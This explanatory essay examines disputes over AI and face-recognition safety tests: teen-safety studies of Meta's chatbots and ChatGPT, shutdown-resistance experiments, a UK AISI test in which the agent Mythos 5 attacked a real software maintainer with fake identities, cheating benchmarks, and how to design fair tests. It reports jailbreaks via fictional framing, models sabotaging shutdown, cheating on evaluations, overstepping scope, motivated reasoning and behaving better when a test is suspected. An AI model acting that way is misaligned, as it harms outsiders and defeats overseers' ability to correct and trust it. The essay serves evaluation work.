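In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Its reporters had held hundreds of test conversations over several months with Meta's own assistant and with user-created characters. Some of the chatbots spoke in celebrity voices that Meta had licensed.

A Meta spokesperson called the use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

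Meta was right that reporters who steer conversations towards sex are not a representative sample of teenagers. But its own figure of 0.02%, or one response in 5,000, contradicts the word "hypothetical". If a teenager received 500 responses in a month and the sexual ones were spread evenly, the chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.9998^500, or almost 10%. In practice, a smaller number of teenagers probably received many such responses each. The share of young users affected would have been more useful than the share of responses. It would also help to know what Meta counted, since "sexual content" could include a sensible answer to a health question.

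Even so, Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main assistant and restricted explicit conversations in the celebrity voices. These changes show that Meta could have prevented at least some of the problem, though they don't show that it was common.

That August, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which made it harder to argue that the reporters had manufactured the problem. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage. The guidelines did not permit chatbots to describe sexual acts to children in role-play, so they do not account for the worst of what the Journal found. But if Meta's rules already allowed romantic talk with children, nobody had to trick a chatbot into it.

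### Researchers posing as 13-year-olds

The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend* (2025), a test of ChatGPT with two parts that are easy to confuse. Researchers first opened three free accounts, each registered to an invented 13-year-old. One persona was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was interested in alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and spent up to two hours in conversation, often accepting ChatGPT's suggestions of what to ask next. When it refused to answer, they said the request was for a friend or a presentation. ChatGPT gave two of the personas harmful advice within two minutes.

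For the second part, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the developer interface. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful, meaning that the answer could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

The 53% therefore does not come from the teenagers' accounts. Education Week (2025) merged the two parts when it wrote that the fake teenagers' prompts had resulted in the 1,200 responses. It also wrote that 47% of the harmful responses led to a message encouraging more harmful behaviour, but the Center's 47% was the share that suggested any follow-up, and the Center said that only some of these encouraged harm.

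The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, argued that nobody could dismiss the results as "rare misuse" because they were reproducible and statistically significant. The results were reproducible. Through the developer interface, 36 of the 60 prompts produced harmful responses, in 638 of their 720 attempts (89%), while the other 24 never produced one.

But this pattern also means the 53% depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. Repeating a prompt 20 times shows how consistently ChatGPT answers it, but adds little information about other prompts. If all 1,200 responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. With the 60 prompts as the sample, it is about 12 points, and even that assumes they were randomly selected from what troubled teenagers ask. But the Center wrote them itself, drawing on earlier research and online forums. They range from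 requests that ChatGPT should clearly refuse to an ordinary health question about whether skin-picking slows healing.

ChatGPT gave harmful responses to 45 of the 60 prompts in the app and 36 through the developer interface, so testing through the interface did not obviously make it look worse. The researchers suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make the model more compliant. Their persistence could also explain the difference, because in the app they talked to ChatGPT at length and pushed past its refusals.

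In the Associated Press story that PBS News carried as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations, and that conversations can begin harmlessly and then change. It did not dispute the method or directly address the findings. The Associated Press had itself reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, and noted that ChatGPT typically gave warnings before going on to detailed plans.

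To get from the Center's test to a rate in real use, one would need another number:

share of conversations with a harmful answer = share with a dangerous request × chance that such a request gets a harmful answer

The Center estimated only how often its own prompts got harmful answers. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a similar request and half of those got a harmful answer, 0.005% of all conversations would include a harmful answer. OpenAI could truthfully call that rare, but there would still be 50,000 harmful answers in a billion conversations.

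### When the user was real

Weeks after the Center's report, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its November 2025 answer in Raine v. OpenAI, the company argued that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had at least contributed to his death. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or from bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

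Raine was a real user, so OpenAI could not argue that real users behave differently from researchers. His parents alleged that he got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying he was writing a story, and that ChatGPT itself had suggested doing so. The Center's researchers had used much the same excuse, which might look contrived in a test.

The terms may affect how a court divides responsibility, but they are poor evidence that the use was unforeseeable. A company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has foreseen that some will try. The Center had also found that ChatGPT did not verify ages or ask for proof of parental consent. American road safety regulators had treated foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot as partly a design problem, and the same reasoning applies to an age rule that the company does not check.

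Raine's case is not evidence of how often such conversations happen, but in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate includes these users whether ChatGPT answered them well or badly.

OpenAI could estimate how many got a harmful answer by having independent raters judge a random sample of those conversations, with names removed. The raters would need to read whole conversations because OpenAI's safeguards can become less reliable in long ones, as the company acknowledged on the day the Raines sued. The Center's 1,200 responses each answered a single prompt, so they could not measure that weakness.

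## Safety tests of frontier models and objections to their settings

Developers and outside testers also red-team the most capable models, known as frontier models, for conduct that would be dangerous even if rare, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into a stranger's computer. In many of these tests the model works as an agent, meaning it uses tools to carry out a long task without supervision.

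These tests seldom have a single threshold, like Amazon's 80%, for a company to object to. Whether a model fails depends instead on several choices: how many times the tester tries, whether the company's safeguards are on, what the instructions allow, which tools the model has, and how bad an answer must be for a grader to count it as a failure.

### The number of attempts

If a model fails in a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

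chance of at least one failure in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula is the same as for database searches, with the number of attempts in place of the number of stored faces. If a model fails once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% in 100 tries, 63% in 1,000, and 95% in 3,000. One tester could therefore truthfully report that the model fails 0.1% of the time, while another could truthfully report that it failed the test.

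A company has a fair complaint if a tester presents the worst of 1,000 answers as what a user would get on the first try. The complaint is much weaker when the test concerns misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can keep asking. It is also weak for agents that customers run millions of times a day, since a one-in-a-million failure would happen daily.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site where the security startup publishes its safety tests, reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to make AI models break their rules in a public contest in November 2026, and that 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the least resistant. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time against Terra and 70% of the time against the least resistant model, but real attempts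 are rarely independent.

The participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. With a 2.8% chance of success per attempt, nearly anyone who tried that often would have succeeded, but only 26% of them did. Either most people gave up after a few tries or a minority were much better than the rest. A skilled attacker's chance per attempt is therefore probably well above 2.8%, and a beginner's below it.

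Prompts also differ in how often they work. Suppose 1% of prompts always work and the others never do. Someone who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of any success, while someone who picks 100 different prompts at random and sends each once has a 63% chance. A tester who reports "100 attempts" needs to say whether they repeated one prompt or tried 100 different ones.

### Instructions, tools and graders

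Companies add safeguards to released models, such as classifiers that block dangerous activity. Testers who want to know what the model itself can do often ask the company to turn these off. Test results also depend on the model's tools, since an agent without internet access cannot attack an outside website regardless of its training.

Changing a test's instructions can change the result severalfold. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model had only 23 runs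 under each set of instructions, so some of those increases could be chance.

Both figures are accurate. A company whose customers write strict warnings can object to the 33.0%, but most people who give an agent a job probably don't think to forbid cheating.

A grader, either a person or another AI model, decides which answers count as failures. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both kinds of grader can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and proposes tasks with built-in cheats that software can detect. When failures are rare, even a good grader can distort the measured rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the grader catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will report about 110 failures, a rate of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. A stricter cutoff would remove many of the false flags but could also discard some of the ten real failures.

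Missed cheating creates the opposite problem by making a model look more capable than it is. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average under the first prompt, but only 26.1% without cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability tests.

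### The shutdown tests

A 2025 dispute over whether models resist being turned off centered on the wording of the instructions. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave models a series of simple problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models did so by sabotaging the shutdown mechanism.

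Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting orders, one to finish the problems and another to allow the shutdown. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning that the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote out in Palisade's test, and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers told the model explicitly that allowing shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. The same change eliminated the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

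Palisade also tested clearer shutdown instructions. One version asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down", a firmer one said it must, and the firmest added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, resistance fell as the instructions became clearer, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disobeyed.

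Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for the paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording of the prompt. With this many trials, chance is not a serious concern, but the choice of prompts still is. The rates of zero under Google DeepMind's wording and 97% under one of Palisade's are both accurate, each for the prompt used.

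Google DeepMind's objection is strong against the claim that models want to stay alive. If a model stops resisting as soon as it learns that shutdown has priority, an unfinished task explains its behaviour better than self-preservation does. The title of Palisade's paper also attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks.

The objection is weaker as a defence of the models' safety. Someone who needs to stop an agent may not have worded the original instructions perfectly, and the phrase "even if you have not completed the task" in Palisade's milder prompt is fairly clear. Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where companies usually put their own rules. Moving the instruction to the user's message would therefore have made the models look better without changing its wording.

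*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also argues that these tests do not provide enough evidence for the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown even where this would lead to catastrophe.

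In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticized such research more broadly. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Palisade's 100,000 trials address the complaint about anecdotes but not the one about human traits, because counting sabotaged shutdowns does not establish a motive. Google DeepMind's change of wording was useful because the two explanations predicted different results.

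### The attack during a British test

In July 2026, UK AISI set agents a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

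In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm.

AISI had left internet access on and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing classifiers. AISI acknowledged that its choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree.

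In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited access to the network that the agent needed for the intended solution, so the exercise may have been impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attempted to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. Anthropic considered the overreach in the worst case somewhat less severe because of the mistake. That is reasonable, but AISI noted that in some runs the agent targeted outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

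The settings made the attack possible, but they do not explain why one model accounted for most of the out-of-scope behavior. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, while the other six models together did so in one of 79. A difference that large would be very unlikely if all the models were equally prone to such behavior. The runs were not fully independent, though, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

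Nine in 43 is 21%, with a wide uncertainty range of about 10% to 36% even without that complication. The rate also comes from a single difficult exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of earlier cyber tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 47,000 records, and a later search found a fourth. The two rates measure different things, since Anthropic counted successful break-ins by several models and AISI counted attempts. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 21% as the share of all tasks in which Mythos 5 would attack an outsider.

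### What the replays showed

During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If the model had been mistaken about this, correcting it should have stopped the attack. AISI tested this by replaying the run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used compaction, a feature of long tasks in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary.

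They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of everything the model did next.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, which puts the true rate in that replay at 89% or more. The researchers also asked the model directly about its situation. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its rate of attack did not change.

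Explicitly forbidding the attack had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs (12%). This supports the objection that AISI should have set clearer limits, but the behaviour did not disappear, whereas the shutdown resistance in Google DeepMind's test did. One reason for caution is that the rule appeared in the summary beside plans for the attack it prohibited, while an operator would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's message.

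The grader's cutoff was also fairly low. Järviniemi and colleagues counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Counting only completed actions could have given lower rates.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic ran its own replays, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those that started early in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include a concern about possible harm to real people. Later in the attack, a correction made almost no difference. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

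The difference between the 13% and AISI's 25 out of 25 may reflect when and how the two teams intervened. AISI added facts when the model was about to submit the code. Anthropic's successful edit came earlier and put the concern about harm into the model's own reasoning. Together, the replays suggest that information about a real target helps little unless the model considers the harm before it starts. Anthropic warned that its replays may not match the original conditions, partly because another Claude model made up the results of the agent's actions.

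The answers Mythos 5 gave when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real also weaken the excuse that it was confused. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in these answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file.

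The researchers called this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks. They had no access to training details, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The pattern in the answers is well supported, and it weakens the defence that anyone in the model's position would have made the same mistake.

Six of the seven models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked after saying that a real person would be harmed. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their words and actions.

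### The model and the product

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that the test ran without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on generally released models such as Fable 5. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If so, the test describes the model but not the product. A simple equation separates the two:

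rate of harmful actions in the product = rate at which the model attempts them × share that the safeguards fail to stop

If a model attempted an attack in 20% of some set of tasks and the safeguards missed one attempt in 100, attacks would get through in 0.2% of those tasks in the product. A test without safeguards measures only how often the model attempts an attack. Citing AISI's nine runs in 43 as a failure rate for Fable 5 would be the same kind of mistake as citing the ACLU's 28 false matches as Rekognition's error rate at a 99% confidence threshold.

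A company that relies on this objection should supply the second factor. For Anthropic, this is the share of such attacks that the classifiers stop and how early they stop them. The word "immediately" is encouraging, but it doesn't give a rate. Järviniemi and colleagues mention a related case that gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic had concluded that a different safeguard, a monitor that reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

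The distinction between model and product is also less clear for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers built into Fable 5. AISI was right that its set-up did not reflect what the public can use, but a test without those classifiers may come close to how the invited organisations use the model. AISI itself warned about agents that developers run internally or give to a few privileged users.

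Testing a model without safeguards is worthwhile even when every customer has them, because a company can change its classifiers within days and attackers may find a way past them. If a tester measures only the finished product, a good result could come from a well-behaved model or from a badly behaved one behind a strong filter. The badly behaved model would become dangerous as soon as the filter failed.

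### Models that suspect a test

The objections so far concern settings that make a model look worse than it is. A test can also make a model look too safe, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated case, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran them on eight models. In each exercise, a model could complete the task within the rules or target an unrelated outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main kind of reason for stopping before that point that appeared in the models' written reasoning.

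| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
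| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. Its rate could well be higher in an easier exercise or with better tools. The runs also repeated the same 100 exercises, so if each exercise counts as one trial, a model that scored zero could still fail in as many as 3% of such exercises.

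The result again depends on what counts as a failure. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to deliver malicious code in 8%. A tester could report either figure as the failure rate, but publishing both, as AISI did, is more useful. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more room.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, and the company and AISI explain this differently. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thought better training might have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of the runs where the researchers could read its full reasoning, while the newer models raised it much more often.

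The effect could be large. Let a be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test of its behaviour:

measured failure rate = a × rate when it suspects + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of runs and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 1% of all runs, it misbehaves in 5% of the runs where it suspects nothing, which is presumably the usual situation in real work. How often a model actually suspects a test is hard to establish, because it may not write down everything that affects its answer.

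A model that concludes the people and computers around it are simulated may instead attack more freely than it would in reality. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% result is therefore weak evidence of what it would do to real targets, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

A company might use this to dismiss every bad result from a simulation. The July incident is a strong reason to reject that, since Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that, in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

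### The same test for every vendor

Companies that test their own models can choose the number of attempts, the instructions and the grader, so differences between their results may reflect only those choices. Gray Swan's tracker, which went online in December 2026, avoids this by running the same private tests on models from different companies.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

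Gray Swan defines the cheating rate as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The rate for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal calls these figures shares of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be only a fifth of a scenario.

Testing models in the same scenarios makes it much harder to blame the scenarios for cheating. A company whose model cheats in most runs might say that the tasks left the model no honest alternative, as AISI's faulty instructions perhaps did. Anyone who makes this objection has to explain why another company's agent almost never cheated in the same scenarios.

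A model that cheated in every run of one of the 25 scenarios, and in no others, would score 4%. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, so nearly all of their distance from GPT-6.2 Astra could come from one scenario. A score of 62.8% requires cheating in at least 16 scenarios. The gap between the top and the bottom of the ranking is therefore reliable, but the order among the leaders could change with a slightly different set of tasks.

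A model's rate is also a poor guide to the rates of its maker's other models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A shared setting can still be wrong for a particular customer. A business's agents might cheat much less under strict rules, as Kouremetis's models did, and the ranking could change if some models respond to such rules better than others. The cheating rate also doesn't measure how much work the agent finished, so an agent that gave up on every task would score 0%.

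Using the same scenarios for every model does not remove the problem of test awareness either, because some models may recognise tests more often than others. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as the tracker's leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, usually recognised AISI's simulation. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests and the weaker models did not, part of its lead could disappear in real work.

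## How to design a test that answers these objections in advance

Vendors usually object that the tester used the wrong threshold, an old version of the system or an unnatural prompt, or did not publish the data. A tester can prepare for all of these objections. The steps are easiest to follow for face recognition, which has the most developed testing standards, but most of the steps also apply to language models.

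### Deciding what to claim

The tester should first write down the claim, because it determines how much evidence the test needs. One example can show that a failure is possible if the record rules out a mistake or a trick. Showing that the failure is frequent requires a sample that resembles real use. To show that it affects one group more than another, the tester needs enough errors to compare the groups.

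The claim should also specify the type of user it concerns. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state whether a test represents a typical user, a specialist or someone with bad intentions. A company can hardly call a prompt unrealistic if the tester has said from the start that it imitates a determined attacker.

### Recording the settings

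On the day of the test, the tester should save dated copies of the vendor's documentation, sample code and terms of use, preferably in a public web archive. This answers the objection that the vendor had always recommended a different threshold. Amazon gave reporters one threshold for police and published a higher one the next day. An archived page would have shown what a customer could read at the time.

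The next step is to report results at the default, recommended and operational settings. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) requires testers to state the thresholds they used and, if different, those recommended for the intended use. It also requires them to report both kinds of error across the whole range of thresholds tested, and discourages single summary figures.

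When users keep their threshold secret, as British police did, a full threshold sweep still helps, because anyone who later learns the setting can look up the result. If the software returns scores, the sweep needs no extra searches, because the tester can set the threshold as low as possible, save every score, and count afterwards how many exceed 80, 95 or 99. For software that labels or sorts, the tester should also publish the coverage at each threshold, since a cutoff like IBM's 99% can leave many people without an answer.

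Some products return only "match" or "no match", so the tester has to repeat the test at each threshold setting. ISO/IEC forbids loosening the setting until the right person matches and then stopping, because that would mix up the effect of the threshold with the effect of extra attempts.

The tester should also log the software version, the date and every run, including those that went well for the vendor. The log shows which version the result describes, even if the company later releases a new one. It also prevents confusion about the number of runs, which arose over the school bus test in Austin.

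### Including people who should match

The tester can show how many more matches the system misses at a higher threshold by searching for each person twice, once with another photograph of that person in the database and once without it, as the National Physical Laboratory did.

The two photographs should be taken about as far apart in time as they would be in real use, because faces change. Two portraits from the same afternoon would make the software look more accurate than it is. The search photographs should also resemble the ones users upload, which for the police are often stills from security cameras.

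ISO/IEC warns that mistakes in collecting the data can easily outnumber the system's own errors. If software makes one false match in 1,000 searches, a single politician with a real arrest record would double the apparent error rate if the correct match were counted as false, so someone has to check the matches by hand. The standard allows testers to discard pictures only under written criteria that they set beforehand, and they must report how many they discarded.

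It also bars testing on people whose pictures were used to develop the system. This is a problem for tests on politicians, because their portraits are all over the internet and usually only the vendor knows what went into its training data. The tester can ask the vendor and publish its answer or refusal.

### Fixing the analysis

The tester should publish a dated plan before collecting any results. Otherwise, the vendor can say that the tester tried several analyses and kept the most damaging one.

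ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) requires the plan for a comparison between groups to name the groups, the size of difference that matters and the number of people needed. The plan must also state the acceptable risk of finding a difference that does not exist and of missing one that does. The standard advises against guessing someone's group from the photograph under test, because lens distortion, for example, could affect both the guess and the match. Asking people, or using what they have said publicly about themselves, is better.

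### How many searches

Suppose the claim is that fewer than 0.1% of searches for someone absent from the database return a false match. By the rule of three, about 3,000 searches without an error support this with 95% confidence.

The tester should plan for more than 3,000 searches, because a product that meets the limit can still make an error during the test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of completing 3,000 searches without an error is 0.9995^3,000, or about 22%. Supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 searches if there is one false match and about 6,300 if there are two. The tester has to fix the number of searches in advance, since otherwise they could stop when the result looks good.

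To measure an error rate rather than only set a limit on it, a tester needs to observe errors. Under the ISO/IEC rule of 30, a tester who observes at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. Getting within 50% takes 11 errors, and getting within 10% takes 260. The ACLU's test produced 28 false matches, two short of the number needed to get within 30%.

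All these figures assume independent searches. Ten photographs of each of 300 people provide less information than single photographs of 3,000 people. A common adjustment is:

effective number of searches = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here n is the total number of searches, m is the number per person, and r is the correlation between results for the same person. If r is 0.5, 3,000 searches of 300 people give about as much information as 545 independent searches.

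Comparing two groups takes far more searches. Let p₁ and p₂ be their false match rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%:

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

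Comparing the two groups takes 47,000 searches in total, about 44,000 more than showing that the overall rate is below 0.1%. If one group's rate is four times the other's (0.1% and 0.4%), about 4,300 searches per group are enough. A tester who can't run that many should say that the test was too small to compare the groups.

### Publishing the data and inviting a rerun

Comparitech published a spreadsheet of every politician whom Rekognition matched at 70% or above, with the photographs and the scores. Readers can use it to work out the result at a higher threshold, such as 88%. Publishing this data answers the complaint that nobody can check the test.

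Arrest photographs are more sensitive, because some show people who have not been convicted. The tester can publish the scores and deposit the images with a university or public body that lets the vendor and other researchers use them under supervision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, has a similar rule for hazardous details, under which the developer shows them to an independent third party whose statement appears in the public report.

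Another reason to keep some test questions private is that companies may train new language models on published ones, deliberately or not. ISED recommends holding back a large share of the questions. If a new model improves on the published questions but not on the private ones, it has probably learned the published questions. NIST started an evaluation programme in 2026 that withholds its test data from models until they are evaluated, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

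The tester should then invite the vendor to repeat the test with the same material, and should promise to publish the outcome. The vendor should change only one thing at a time, which Amazon did not do when it reran the Congress test. A vendor that declines an open invitation has weaker grounds to complain about the method.

The report should also disclose who paid for the test and what they stood to gain. Disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest like those behind the Tesla films, but it prevents suspicion that the testers hid one.

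### The Congress test, redesigned

In July 2018 the ACLU could have saved a copy of Amazon's documentation, deposited a test plan and loaded its 25,000 arrest photographs into two databases. It would have added an older photograph of each of the 535 members of Congress to one database. It would then have searched both databases for every member's current portrait, 1,070 searches in all, with the threshold set to zero.

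The database without the members shows how often Rekognition returns a false match, and the other shows how often it finds the right person. From the saved scores, the ACLU could have reported both at these settings:

| Threshold | Why it belongs in the report |
|---|---|
| None, with a ranked list | The sheriff's office in Oregon said it used no threshold |
| 80% | Rekognition's default |
| 85% | The ACLU's reading of Amazon's blog post about police use |
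| 95% | The minimum that Amazon's spokesperson advised for police |
| 99% | The figure in Amazon's published reply |

A false match rate is meaningless for the ranked list, so the useful result is how often the right person appears among the first few faces.

With 535 searches, the missed match rate would be fairly precise. If Rekognition missed 10% of members at the 99% threshold, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Measuring this rate would have tested Amazon's advice, since a threshold that excluded a tenth of correct matches in good portraits would probably exclude more in poor ones.

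To check Amazon's suggestion that the arrest photographs might have skewed the results, the ACLU could have added a third database with equal numbers of photographs from each racial group. If members of colour still had more false matches, the make-up of the database could not be the whole explanation.

Congress is too small for a reliable comparison by race, though. Detecting a gap like the one the ACLU found (about 10% against 4%) takes about 280 people in each group, by the formula for comparing two groups, and Congress had 107 members of colour. With its group sizes, the ACLU's test had only about a 50% chance of detecting such a gap.

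Adding the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators to the test would help. If Rekognition made no false matches among about 7,900 politicians at a 99% confidence threshold, the true rate would probably be below 0.04% per search. But even this group is much too small to detect a difference between a false-match rate of 0.1% for white people and 0.2% for everyone else. The ACLU could have produced more errors from the same politicians by enlarging the database, but many of those errors might have involved the same few people with common features.

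This redesign would have answered most of Amazon's objections. Amazon could still have said that 80% was the wrong threshold for the police, but readers would have had the results at 99% in the same table. Amazon could not have complained about unpublished data, and the third database would have tested its claim that the set of photographs was skewed.

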